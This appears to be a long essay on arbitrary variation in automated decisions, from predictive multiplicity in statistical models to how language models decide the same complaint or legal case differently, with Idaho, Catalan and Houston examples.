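The parties settled later that year on the basis of these plans, which the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) lists. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the plaintiffs, the state still had no fair replacement system years later, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed things up.

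The ruling does not show that any particular budget would have been different if the department had prepared its records differently, because nobody had made that comparison. Most of the exclusions were individually reasonable, since a statistician can learn little from a record with no assessment. But staff could have traced the mismatched numbers, recovered the missing assessments or given more weight to the Caldwell region, and each of these would probably have changed the dollar value of some boxes.

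According to a summary of the 2015 appeal on the legal research site Midpage, Idaho changed the formula's variables, weights and starting sum in July 2011, and many budgets fell. A participant whose needs had not changed since the year before could get a smaller budget because the department had rebuilt the formula.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

A developer who trains a model looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on past records. Often several rules tie or nearly tie. Records never contain everything that determines whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime, so even the best rule is wrong about many people. Two rules can make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

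*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives a small example that can be read as a loan decision. A lender has records of 100 past borrowers who each answered two yes/no questions, with 25 borrowers for each combination of answers. Everyone who answered yes to exactly one question repaid, and everyone else defaulted. The lender wants a linear rule, which gives points for each answer and lends if the total passes a cutoff. No linear rule can be right about all four groups, but four rules are each right about three.

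| Answers | What happened | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | Defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | lend (wrong) |
| No, yes | Repaid | lend | lend | refuse (wrong) | lend |
| Yes, no | Repaid | lend | refuse (wrong) | lend | lend |
| Yes, yes | Defaulted | lend (wrong) | refuse | refuse | refuse |

All four rules are 75% accurate, but any two of them reach opposite decisions on 50 of the 100 borrowers. This is called predictive multiplicity, and the records give the lender no reason to prefer one rule to another.

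To measure it, researchers first decide which models count as good. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the share of records that model $h$ gets wrong, $h_0$ the most accurate model of a given type $\mathcal{H}$, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The set of good models is

$$S_\epsilon = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(h_0) + \epsilon\}.$$

Many researchers call this the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Marx and colleagues allow a tolerance because a model that does slightly worse on past records may do better on new people.

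Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least two good models disagree. For $n$ people,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h,h' \in S_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h'(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Among the 100 borrowers, ambiguity is 100%, because one of the four rules dissents about every group.

Self-consistency is the chance that two models, picked at random, agree about a given person. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, credit the measure to a 2024 paper by Cooper and colleagues, who retrained the same kind of model on different samples of the same size, and they extend it to any finite set of models. If $k$ of $K$ models say yes to person $x$, then $k(K-k)$ pairs disagree, so

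$$SC(x) = 1 - \frac{k(K-k)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

Each borrower has three rules on one side and one on the other. Three of the six possible pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 50%.

If the four rules had all been wrong about the same 25 borrowers, they would have agreed about everybody, and their accuracy would still have been 75%. An agency therefore cannot tell from a model's accuracy how many decisions would stay the same if it switched to an equally accurate model.

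### Filling the gaps in other people's records

Idaho dropped incomplete records. A developer who keeps them usually has to fill in the blanks, and even the simplest methods can give very different results. Suppose five past borrowers reported monthly incomes of £800, £900, £1,000, £1,100 and £6,200, and a sixth, who defaulted, left the question blank. Filling the blank with the mean of the other five gives £2,000, and filling it with the median gives £1,000. The model would be trained on a default by someone with a comfortable income in the first case and a modest income in the second.

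Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, measured how much such choices affect disagreement between models. In one test, they used American census data from New Mexico to predict people's incomes. They set aside a fifth of the records for testing, deleted values at random from the rest and filled the gaps in several ways, including five standard methods such as using the average, the most common value or the average of the five most similar records. They trained 100 models on each completed dataset, kept those that fitted it well enough, and counted how many people in the test records the remaining models disagreed about.

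Ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24% depending on the imputation method. The extremes came from two additional methods that Ganesh and colleagues designed to lower or raise ambiguity. For each incomplete record, both choose among the versions completed by the standard methods. One picks the version for which a preliminary model's prediction is least confident, and the other picks the version for which it is most confident. The gap in ambiguity between the two methods was wider when more values were missing.

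Surprisingly, the less confident choices led to less disagreement among models. Ganesh and colleagues applied the same pass mark to models from every version of the data. When records are harder to classify, fewer models pass, which leaves less room for disagreement. Earlier researchers had found more disagreement on harder prediction tasks, but they set a new pass mark for each task. An agency should not treat low disagreement as a sign that its developers filled in missing values well.

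Each figure compares models trained on the same completed records, so the gap of ten percentage points is not the share of people whose predictions changed when the filling method did. The researchers did not report that share. It could be above ten percent, since people can move in and out of the disputed group while its size stays the same. It could also be lower, because models can disagree about a person under one filling method while the model an agency actually uses gives that person the same answer under both.

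The experiment also differs from Idaho's situation because Ganesh and colleagues deleted values at random, whereas Idaho's gaps clustered in one region. When gaps cluster, people with complete records may differ from those without, and filling blanks from the complete records can carry that difference into the model.

### Sorting people into categories

Developers often replace an exact age or income with a band, a step called binning. If the bands are decades, a woman of 39 is in the same band as a man of 31. If the developer instead splits the population into four groups of equal size, she may share a band with people of 45. The model receives the same age value for everyone in a band.

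*One Model Many Scores* treated binning as one of nine choices a developer might make when predicting which low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. The researchers tried four ways of handling age, including leaving it unbinned, and four ways of handling income. They also varied whether the model used people's race, which small racial groups they dropped from the training data, and where they set the cutoff, among other choices. They trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations.

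The researchers scored each model for disparity between racial groups. The score is the largest gap between any two groups in how often the model correctly predicts coverage or how often it wrongly predicts it. Scores ranged from 0, meaning no gap, to 1, the largest possible gap. The way the researchers divided records between training and testing, together with the cutoff, explained about three-quarters of the variation in scores. Each effect involving income bands explained less than 1%.

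The full range from 0 to 1 probably overstates how much the choices mattered. The disparity score depends on the worst gap among nine racial groups, and the smallest group had about 0.01% of the training records, so a few predictions about that group can push the score to an extreme. The researchers also scored each finished model in 28 ways, for example by merging the minority groups or by testing only on Los Angeles. For about 95% of models, the score varied by 0.9 or more across these methods, although nobody's prediction had changed. The score may also stay the same when individual decisions change, for example if equal numbers of people in each group swap a yes for a no. Agencies that want to know about arbitrary variation therefore have to count individual decisions as well.

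Data preparation easily goes unnoticed in fairness research. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 fairness papers for *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. For half of the prediction experiments, readers could not tell which facts about people the model used, or had to guess.

Nine of the papers used the same dataset, about phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits. They prepared it in seven ways. Some used a longer version of the data than others. They also differed on whether to protect people from discrimination by age, job or marital status, and they divided customers into two age groups in three ways.

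Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 kinds of model on all seven versions and ranked them by performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.747 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The fairness rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second least fair on another.

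This is partly to be expected, because a model that treats age groups evenly may still treat married and single people unevenly. But it matters to an agency choosing software, because a supplier's claim that its model was the fairest of those it tried may be true only for the way the supplier grouped people.

The choice of categories can also exclude people from the data. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and a dataset that journalists published about it has six racial categories. Of the 59 papers whose handling of race Simson and colleagues could reconstruct, one kept all six categories, 38 discarded some people and 20 merged groups. Asian and Native American defendants remained separate groups only in the paper that kept all six. Simson and colleagues studied only research, so agencies may do better or worse.

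### Training the same model again

A model can change even if its developers prepare the data the same way. Training a neural network starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different model. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images such as X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

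In the main experiment, statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best network in their group. Yet the 50 copies were often not unanimous about an image. They disagreed about 1.2% of blood cell images for one design, and about 50% of breast ultrasounds for another. A hospital that had deployed a single copy could not have known which of its results depended on the random start.

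Lockfisch and colleagues also replaced a smaller network with a larger one. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, accuracy hardly changed, but 5.2% of images moved into or out of the disputed group. So an upgrade that barely changes overall accuracy can still change which patients' results depend on which copy of the model is used.

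Fitting a formula like Idaho's involves no random starting point, so refitting it to the same records by the same method would give the same budgets. The formula changes when the records change. Recalculating it every year, as the Idaho court wanted, keeps it up to date but also means that everyone's budget is calculated with new weights each year.

### How many people are affected

In 2020, Marx and colleagues published the first widely cited counts of people who could get the opposite prediction from a rule almost as accurate as the best one. They used eight American datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court. In the COMPAS data, which covered 5,380 people, the best linear rule was wrong about 32.7% of them. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate rule that would reverse that person's prediction. For 44% of people, that rule was at most one percentage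 point less accurate than the best. Across the eight datasets, the share of such people ranged from 4% to 53%.

The 44% is a worst-case count because it can combine a different rule for every person, and no court could use all those rules at once. Marx and colleagues therefore also calculated discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that would change if the court switched to any single good rule. This was 17%. When they trained 1,100 models with ordinary software, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, because such software searches only a small part of the set of good models.

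In a second COMPAS dataset, on arrests for violent crimes, 72.9% of African Americans had a prediction that some good model would reverse, compared with 37.2% of white people.

Singh and Castillo found much milder disagreement among possible replacements for a system in use. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending from 43 facts about each prisoner. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built simple points-based replacements and collected 78 with nearly the same accuracy and similar error rates across groups. They tested these on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models agreed on 91% of people on average, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%.

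They also worked out how bad the disagreement could have been. If $K$ models are wrong about an average of $\mu$ models' worth of predictions per person (that is, $K$ times the average error rate), and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, then

$$\text{average } SC \ge 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

For the four lending rules, $K = 4$ and the error rate is 25%, so $\mu = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and the minimum is $1 - 3/6$, or 50%. The rules reach this minimum because their mistakes are spread evenly over the borrowers. For 78 models that each have an error rate of 35%, roughly that of Singh and Castillo's basic points system, the minimum is about 54%.

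The Catalan models stayed far above the minimum because they mostly made mistakes about the same people. They gave quite different weights to the 43 facts, but disagreed mainly about prisoners whose scores were close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements also helped. For instance, every model had to lower a prisoner's predicted risk for progress in rehabilitation, which excluded many rules that earlier studies would have counted as good.

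The result is good evidence that a large set of good models need not disagree widely. But the 78 models are only a sample of the good ones, because the search was time-limited. Some of them disagreed about a little over 30% of people, and a search like that of Marx and colleagues could well find more disagreement.

Second, all 78 models learned from the same prepared records. Singh and Castillo counted someone as a reoffender if they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the five years would not be up before the test year began, so the researchers could include only those who had already returned. Everyone from those years in the training data was a reoffender, while the rate among people released in 2019 was 29%. The researchers kept these records because models trained without them were less accurate. If this choice made the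 models too pessimistic, it probably affected all 78, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. Detecting the effect requires preparing the records differently and training again.

### What a person affected needs to know

Suppose an agency trains 100 equally good models. One refuses Ana and 99 accept her, while 50 refuse Ben and 50 accept him. Ambiguity counts Ana and Ben equally because the models disagree about both. Self-consistency, the chance that two of the models picked at random agree, is 98% for Ana and just under 50% for Ben, so it better reflects how much each decision depends on luck.

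An average over everybody can obscure how often the models disagree about some people. If all the Catalan models agree about 70% of people, and two random models agree 91% of the time overall, then for the other 30% of people they agree only about 70% of the time. Two models would agree roughly that often if 18 in every 100 models disagreed with the rest about each person.

Even a person's own self-consistency doesn't show whether most models would accept or refuse her. It is 82% both for someone whom 10 of 100 models refuse and for someone whom 90 refuse. If the agency's model refuses both, the first was unlucky, while the second would probably have been refused anyway. The most useful figure for a person who has been refused is the share of good models that would have accepted her. Whether this bad luck wrongs her is a separate moral question.

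The worst-case count is more useful to a regulator or a court. It shows how much room a developer has to choose a model that disadvantages particular people without a visible loss of accuracy. It can also undermine an agency's claim that the data required a certain result. But when a computer has searched thousands of rules for one that reverses a person's decision, finding one reveals little about how likely she was to get a different decision.

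Expected rates are also sensitive to how the models are sampled. The same person's rate can differ depending on whether the random starting point, the sample of records or the method of filling blanks is varied, and none of these is the natural choice. Anyone who reports such a rate should say what they varied and why those alternatives were defensible.

Idaho could have made the calculation by repairing its 2009 and 2010 records in several reasonable ways and refitting the formula each time, which would have given each participant a range of budgets. A participant whose budget varied by $8,000, rather than $200, would have had good reason to ask for a human review.

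## Wording, order and format: how language models decide the same facts differently

The software in Idaho received answers to a six-page form, so how well anyone wrote made no difference. A language model takes in whole texts, such as complaint letters or interview transcripts, including their wording, layout and order. Two letters with the same facts can therefore lead to different decisions, and sometimes the same letter gets different answers when an official submits it twice.

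### Why wording affects the result

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often words or parts of words. A common word usually makes one token, while a misspelt word may break into several. "£1,050", "£1050" and "1050 pounds" become different sequences of tokens. The model then runs one calculation on the whole sequence and scores every token that could come next. A spelling mistake or a line break enters this calculation in the same way as the size of a debt, because no separate step extracts the facts and discards the rest.

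Developers train a language model to predict text, and it can learn any pattern in the training text that helps, including links between how people write and what happens to them. If well-written complaints in that text tended to succeed, good grammar may raise the score the model gives a favourable answer. Layout can matter for similar reasons, which may be why Zhang and colleagues could change answers about a blood donor by turning a row of figures into a table.

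The order of the possible answers in a prompt can matter too. In his study of consumer complaints, Priest asked a system called Jev to choose among three remedies, listed in all six possible orders. Jev chose the same remedy in every order for 85% of the texts.

The position of a fact in a long file can affect the result. In a 2023 experiment, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models 10 to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models answered best when it came near the beginning or the end. Newer models handle long texts better, but a caseworker could still affect the result by putting a payslip on page 30 of a 60-page file.

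### Why the same text can get two answers

A model normally picks each next token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the model picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token every time. In theory, a model at temperature 0 therefore gives the same output for the same input, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

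Suppose a model must answer "grant" or "refuse", and rewording the file raises its score for "refuse" from 1.6 to 2.1 while its score for "grant" stays at 2.0. The table shows the chance that the model answers "grant".

| Version of the file | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Reworded | 48% | 45% | 0% |

The rewording slightly lowers the claimant's chances at temperature 1 but makes her lose the claim at temperature 0. An agency that sets the temperature to 0 removes the random variation between runs, but a small change in wording can then decide a close case.

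In practice, temperature 0 does not always remove the randomness. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230 and round the result back to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,238 and round that to 1,240.

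A server usually processes many people's requests together in a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size changes as other people use the server, so a claimant's scores depend slightly on how busy it is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher.

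To show the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and received 80 different texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, while eight gave it as New York City, and the texts diverged further after that. When the engineers changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 texts were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

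*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as an engineering problem that can be solved. But an agency that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to solve it. Some providers let users fix the "seed", the starting point for the random choices, but according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026) this only deals with random sampling and leaves the rounding differences in place. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these differences shift token probabilities, so they may also affect results at higher temperatures.

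*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses can also change with the number and type of processors. This variation is worse for reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, because a tiny difference in an early step can lead to a different line of reasoning.

### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest's study separates the effect of wording from most of these other causes. He took the complaints from a public database run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place (city, suburb and countryside), two levels of education and three levels of social and economic status.

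GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then acted as complaint handlers, each deciding the versions it had written. They could choose no action, a correction without money, or a payment. A third system, Jev, decided both sets. Jev gives a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer, so Priest set a cutoff at which it chose payment as often as the GPT model deciding the same texts.

Priest explored the method on 2,000 complaints, then fixed his main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new ones. The table shows results for the new complaints. He calculated the figures for individual complaints after seeing the main results, so they are descriptive and do not test a prediction he had made.

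| System | Versions that received money | Two versions of one complaint got different monetary decisions | Complaints on which the 36 versions disagreed about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4%, to match | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

The percentages in the third column are small partly because most complaints received no money in any style. The risk is greater for someone whose complaint succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini, two versions of the same complaint get different outcomes in 3.8% of pairs, so in half of those, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version gets money and the second does not. Since 8.6% of versions get money, about 22% of the successful ones would have failed if the customer had sent another version chosen at random. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 28%.

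Some of this variation would occur even with identical wording. When Jev scored 1,000 texts a second time, its top choice of remedy changed in 2.5% of them. GPT-4o-mini, run at temperature 0 on identical texts two days apart, gave a different remedy for 2.8% of them.

Priest also broke down the variation in Jev's probability of paying money between versions of the same complaint. About 47% came from which model did the rewriting, 39% mostly from the particular rewrite, and 12% from the order of the options and repeat scoring. The type of writer accounted for about 1.6%, counting only effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites. If the same holds for real customers who use AI tools to write complaints, their choice of tool may affect the decision more than the age or education that the style suggests.

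A system that ignored the text would make very stable decisions, so Priest checked that all three systems reacted to facts. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints, either adding a documented bank error and a dollar loss or changing the story so that the customer was to blame. GPT-4o-mini's rate of paying money was 91.5 percentage points higher with the first edit than with the second. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), the effect of these facts was 49 to 387 times as large as each system's biggest gap between groups of writers. But that ratio uses average gaps, so it does not show that individual decisions were stable.

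Priest's audit of the rewrites suggested that altered facts do not explain most of the instability. On the 40 complaints in the audit, GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint 5.0% of the time. The rate was 4.7% after Priest excluded the versions an auditor had flagged. The auditors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, caught at least 98% of the deliberate changes he used to test them. Only 0.3% of rewrites changed a dollar amount, the easiest alteration to check.

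Groups of writers fared almost equally on average. Styles associated with older, college-educated or better-off people did slightly better, while city and country styles fared about the same as each other. On the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in the share receiving money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles under GPT-4o-mini. When Priest added the 2,000 exploratory complaints, the gap between high- and low-status styles reached 0.84 points. GPT-4o-mini's gaps were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar, formality and politeness, and its education gap was larger when the style was easy to recognise.

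These styles are a model's imitation of how such people write, so real differences may be larger or smaller. Priest did not test dialects or writing by people who speak English as a second language. The study also has no correct remedy for each complaint to compare the decisions with, so it measures how much decisions vary, not how often they are wrong.

### Rewriting everything in one style

If differences in style cause the gaps, one remedy is to rewrite every complaint in the same style before deciding it. Priest tried this on the 36 versions of 500 complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each version in plain, polite English with the events in order, and then GPT-4o-mini and Jev decided the rewritten complaints.

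On the scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap shrank by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The improvement was smaller when measured in payments, with the education gap falling from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points and the status gap from 0.80 to 0.42. GPT-4o-mini still responded to the edited facts almost exactly as strongly as before. A repeat on 100 of the complaints, with all decisions made on one day, was too small to confirm the reduction.

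For Jev, rewriting the complaints reversed two gaps. Complaints in the style of older or college-educated people did slightly better than the others before rewriting, and slightly worse by a similar amount afterwards. An agency that adopted this remedy after testing it on GPT-4o-mini and then switched to Jev could end up favouring the opposite groups.

Rewriting the complaints in a standard style hardly made individual decisions steadier. For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 on the same scale, which could be chance, and for Jev it did not fall at all. Priest's explanation is that the rewrite is itself another rewording. The 36 versions become more alike but not identical, and a close case can still be decided either way.

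He then rewrote each version in three standard styles and took a majority vote. The share of pairs with different monetary decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, but this took three times as much processing. Rewriting also risks changing the facts, and at least one auditor flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the standardised texts.

### Group disparity and arbitrary variation

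Priest's results show why group disparity, a difference in average results between groups, needs separate measurement from arbitrary variation in one person's result. Suppose a firm receives every complaint in two styles, A and B. Let $b$ be the share of complaints that get money only in style A, and $c$ the share that get money only in style B. Then

$$\text{gap between the styles} = b - c, \qquad \text{flip rate} = b + c.$$

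If 30 of 1,000 complaints get money only in style A and another 30 only in style B, the gap between the styles is zero, but the decision depends on style for 60 customers, a flip rate of 6%. If all 60 get money only in style A, the flip rate is still 6%, but the gap is 6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's results were closer to the first case. If a single pair of styles had both its 3.8% flip rate and its largest gap of 0.47 points, about 21 complaints in 1,000 would get money only in the favoured style and 17 only in the other. A firm that checked only for differences between groups would find a gap of 4 or 5 complaints and miss the 38 whose result depended on style.

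A system can also produce a gap between groups when its flip rate, the share of decisions that change with rewording, is zero. Suppose a firm pays only customers who enclose a paper statement, however they word their requests. If 120 of 1,000 older customers and 60 of 1,000 younger customers enclose one, the firm pays 12% of the older group and 6% of the younger, a gap of 6 percentage points. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether the firm has a good reason to insist on paper.

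Priest's method could not detect a gap of that kind. When every group's versions come from the same complaints, the gap between two styles cannot exceed their flip rate, because $|b - c| \le b + c$. To measure disparity among its real customers, a firm has to compare their actual results as well as run a rewriting test.

### Procedural details in criminal sentencing

Research on models as judges also shows both problems. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases. They started from 1,100 court judgments and changed one detail at a time. They tested 65 kinds of detail, including the defendant's sex, the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded cases where the law makes the detail relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

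At temperature 0, changing a detail changed the sentence in between 15% and 18% of judgments on average (the article gives both figures). This measure counts a one-month difference the same as a ten-year difference. It also includes any changes that would have happened if the researchers had asked the same question again, so it probably overstates the effect of the details.

The evidence of bias does not have this weakness, because it concerns changes in a consistent direction. In 14 of the 15 models run at temperature 0, the number of details that consistently lengthened or shortened sentences was higher than chance would explain. When sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences, as some studies of real courts have also found.

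Procedural details had slightly more influence than details of the crime and the people involved in it. The level of the court and the type of pre-trial restriction, such as detention or bail, were among the most influential details. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model trained on court records may associate them with long sentences. But the facts of a case are the same whichever court hears it, so the level of the court should not make the sentence longer.

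Models whose prison sentences varied more showed fewer biases, and Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide a bias without removing it. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones were more biased, perhaps because they had also learned the biases of real courts. However, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use step-by-step reasoning, and within this group the newer ones were no fairer.

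### Sympathy and clear rules

Human judges also react to things that should not count. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided the same war crimes appeal. The experiment varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unrepentant man's conviction, and they gave the earlier ruling little weight.

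Posner and Saran ran the case 100 times with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model generally followed the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. When the ruling supported the remorseful man's conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did.

The result was less clear with other models. Across four models that could process the full case file, the defendant's character had an effect in four of eight runs. In one of those four runs, the remorseful defendant did worse. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect appeared at one temperature but not at another, so a technical setting determined whether an irrelevant fact affected the decision.

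Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle signs of the defendant's character because it received only summaries of the longest documents. But they report that those signs were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which it received in full. The wording of the task also mattered. When they asked GPT-4o to judge, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, its answers did vary with the defendant's character.

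*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a second experiment by the same researchers, used a more ordinary case. A woman was injured in a car accident in one state, but she and the driver lived in another, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while the other had no cap, so she would be entitled to $750,000 there. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also gave it in every test. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case gave the correct answer 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

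GPT-5's answers were perfectly consistent even though users cannot lower its temperature to reduce randomness. Its score, however, depends on the assumption that the case had one right answer. In half of the versions, the judge had to find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, and Posner and Saran doubt that this is always the state where both people lived. They think some judges may have used the leeway in this test to avoid a cap they considered unjust, since judges applied the cap in 31% of cases when the law required it in 46%. Such a judge is less predictable for a claimant than GPT-5 but may be more willing to listen to why a rule would treat her badly.

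### Hard legal questions

Models are much less consistent when good judges disagree about the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each case to a few paragraphs, with the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models 20 times each who should win, using identical text and temperature 0 every time.

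Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These figures count a question as unstable even if a single answer out of 20 differed. Two answers picked at random differ 10% of the time when the split is 19 to 1 and 53% of the time when it is even. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the unstable questions were disproportionately ones where only one or two answers differed from the rest.

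Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, so instability usually depended more on the model than on the question. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only a different weighing of the arguments. Virginia's Supreme Court once removed a judge who had tossed a coin in a custody case, but a reader could not tell from the reasoning in these answers that chance had played a part.

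Some judges and scholars have proposed asking language models for the ordinary meaning of a word in a statute or contract. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested this and found that the answers changed with the phrasing of the question and the family and size of the model. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

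All the models in these legal experiments came out before 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, and the three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested most thoroughly came out in 2024. Their successors may well be steadier on hard questions, since o1, an early reasoning model, was unstable on 28% of a sample of 50 questions chosen to represent GPT-4o's range. But in Priest's complaint study, GPT-5-mini changed its monetary decisions between styles more often than the older GPT-4o-mini. Jev was given the same texts as GPT-5-mini and paid money equally often, but changed its decisions less than half as often as GPT-5-mini did.

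## Notice, hearing and reasons when the input has been altered

Courts seldom treat inconsistency as unlawful in itself, so a customer who lost money because of how she worded a complaint would struggle to win by showing that a different wording succeeded. She may do better by relying on the older duties to give notice, hear the person and give reasons. These duties only work if the person and the decision-maker are considering the same case. Input preparation can leave them considering different cases, and she can complain about that without comparing herself with anybody.

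### Notice of the figures, the period and the category

Suppose the woman with two four-weekly pay days in October gets a letter telling her only that her income was over the limit. Her wage has not changed, so she does not know how to respond. If the letter listed the two pay dates and the month the software used, she could reply that the payments cover eight weeks' work. The agency might still refuse her, but she would have argued the point that decided her case.

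In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Keats Citron explains that American notices should cover the issues, the government's evidence and how the agency will decide. In *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices inadequate because they did not tell claimants that they had broken a rule of thumb. An averaging period can be this kind of unpublished rule, which staff apply to everyone.

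Citron gives the example of Colorado's benefits software, which asked caseworkers whether a food stamp applicant was homeless and, if so, whether they were a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. A refusal might result from the answer to that question or from a programmer's mistake, such as a definition of homelessness that left out people staying with relatives, whom federal law counts as homeless for up to 90 days. The software kept no record of the rules it had applied, so neither the applicant nor a hearing officer could tell why the application was refused. The applicant needs a hearing if the caseworker entered a wrong fact, but if the programmers in effect made a new rule, Citron argues that the public should have had a chance to comment on it.

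### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district gave its teachers much more information than this, but not enough to check a score. From 2011 to 2015 it rated them partly on their pupils' progress in standardised tests. This progress counted for half of a teacher's appraisal until 2014 and 30% in the last year. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), SAS kept the program secret from both the district and the teachers.

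SAS compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain that score is, and used the resulting index to place the teacher in one of five groups.

| Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
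| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Under −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher's score is −3.00, with a standard error of 1.50. Her index is −2.00, and she is rated "below". If the standard error were 1.49, her index would be −2.01, and she would be rated "well below". The teachers' expert told the court that there is no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

In 2012 the district made poor pupil growth a ground for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported "exiting" between 20% and 25% of them in each of the next few years. The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post, so none went through a termination hearing.

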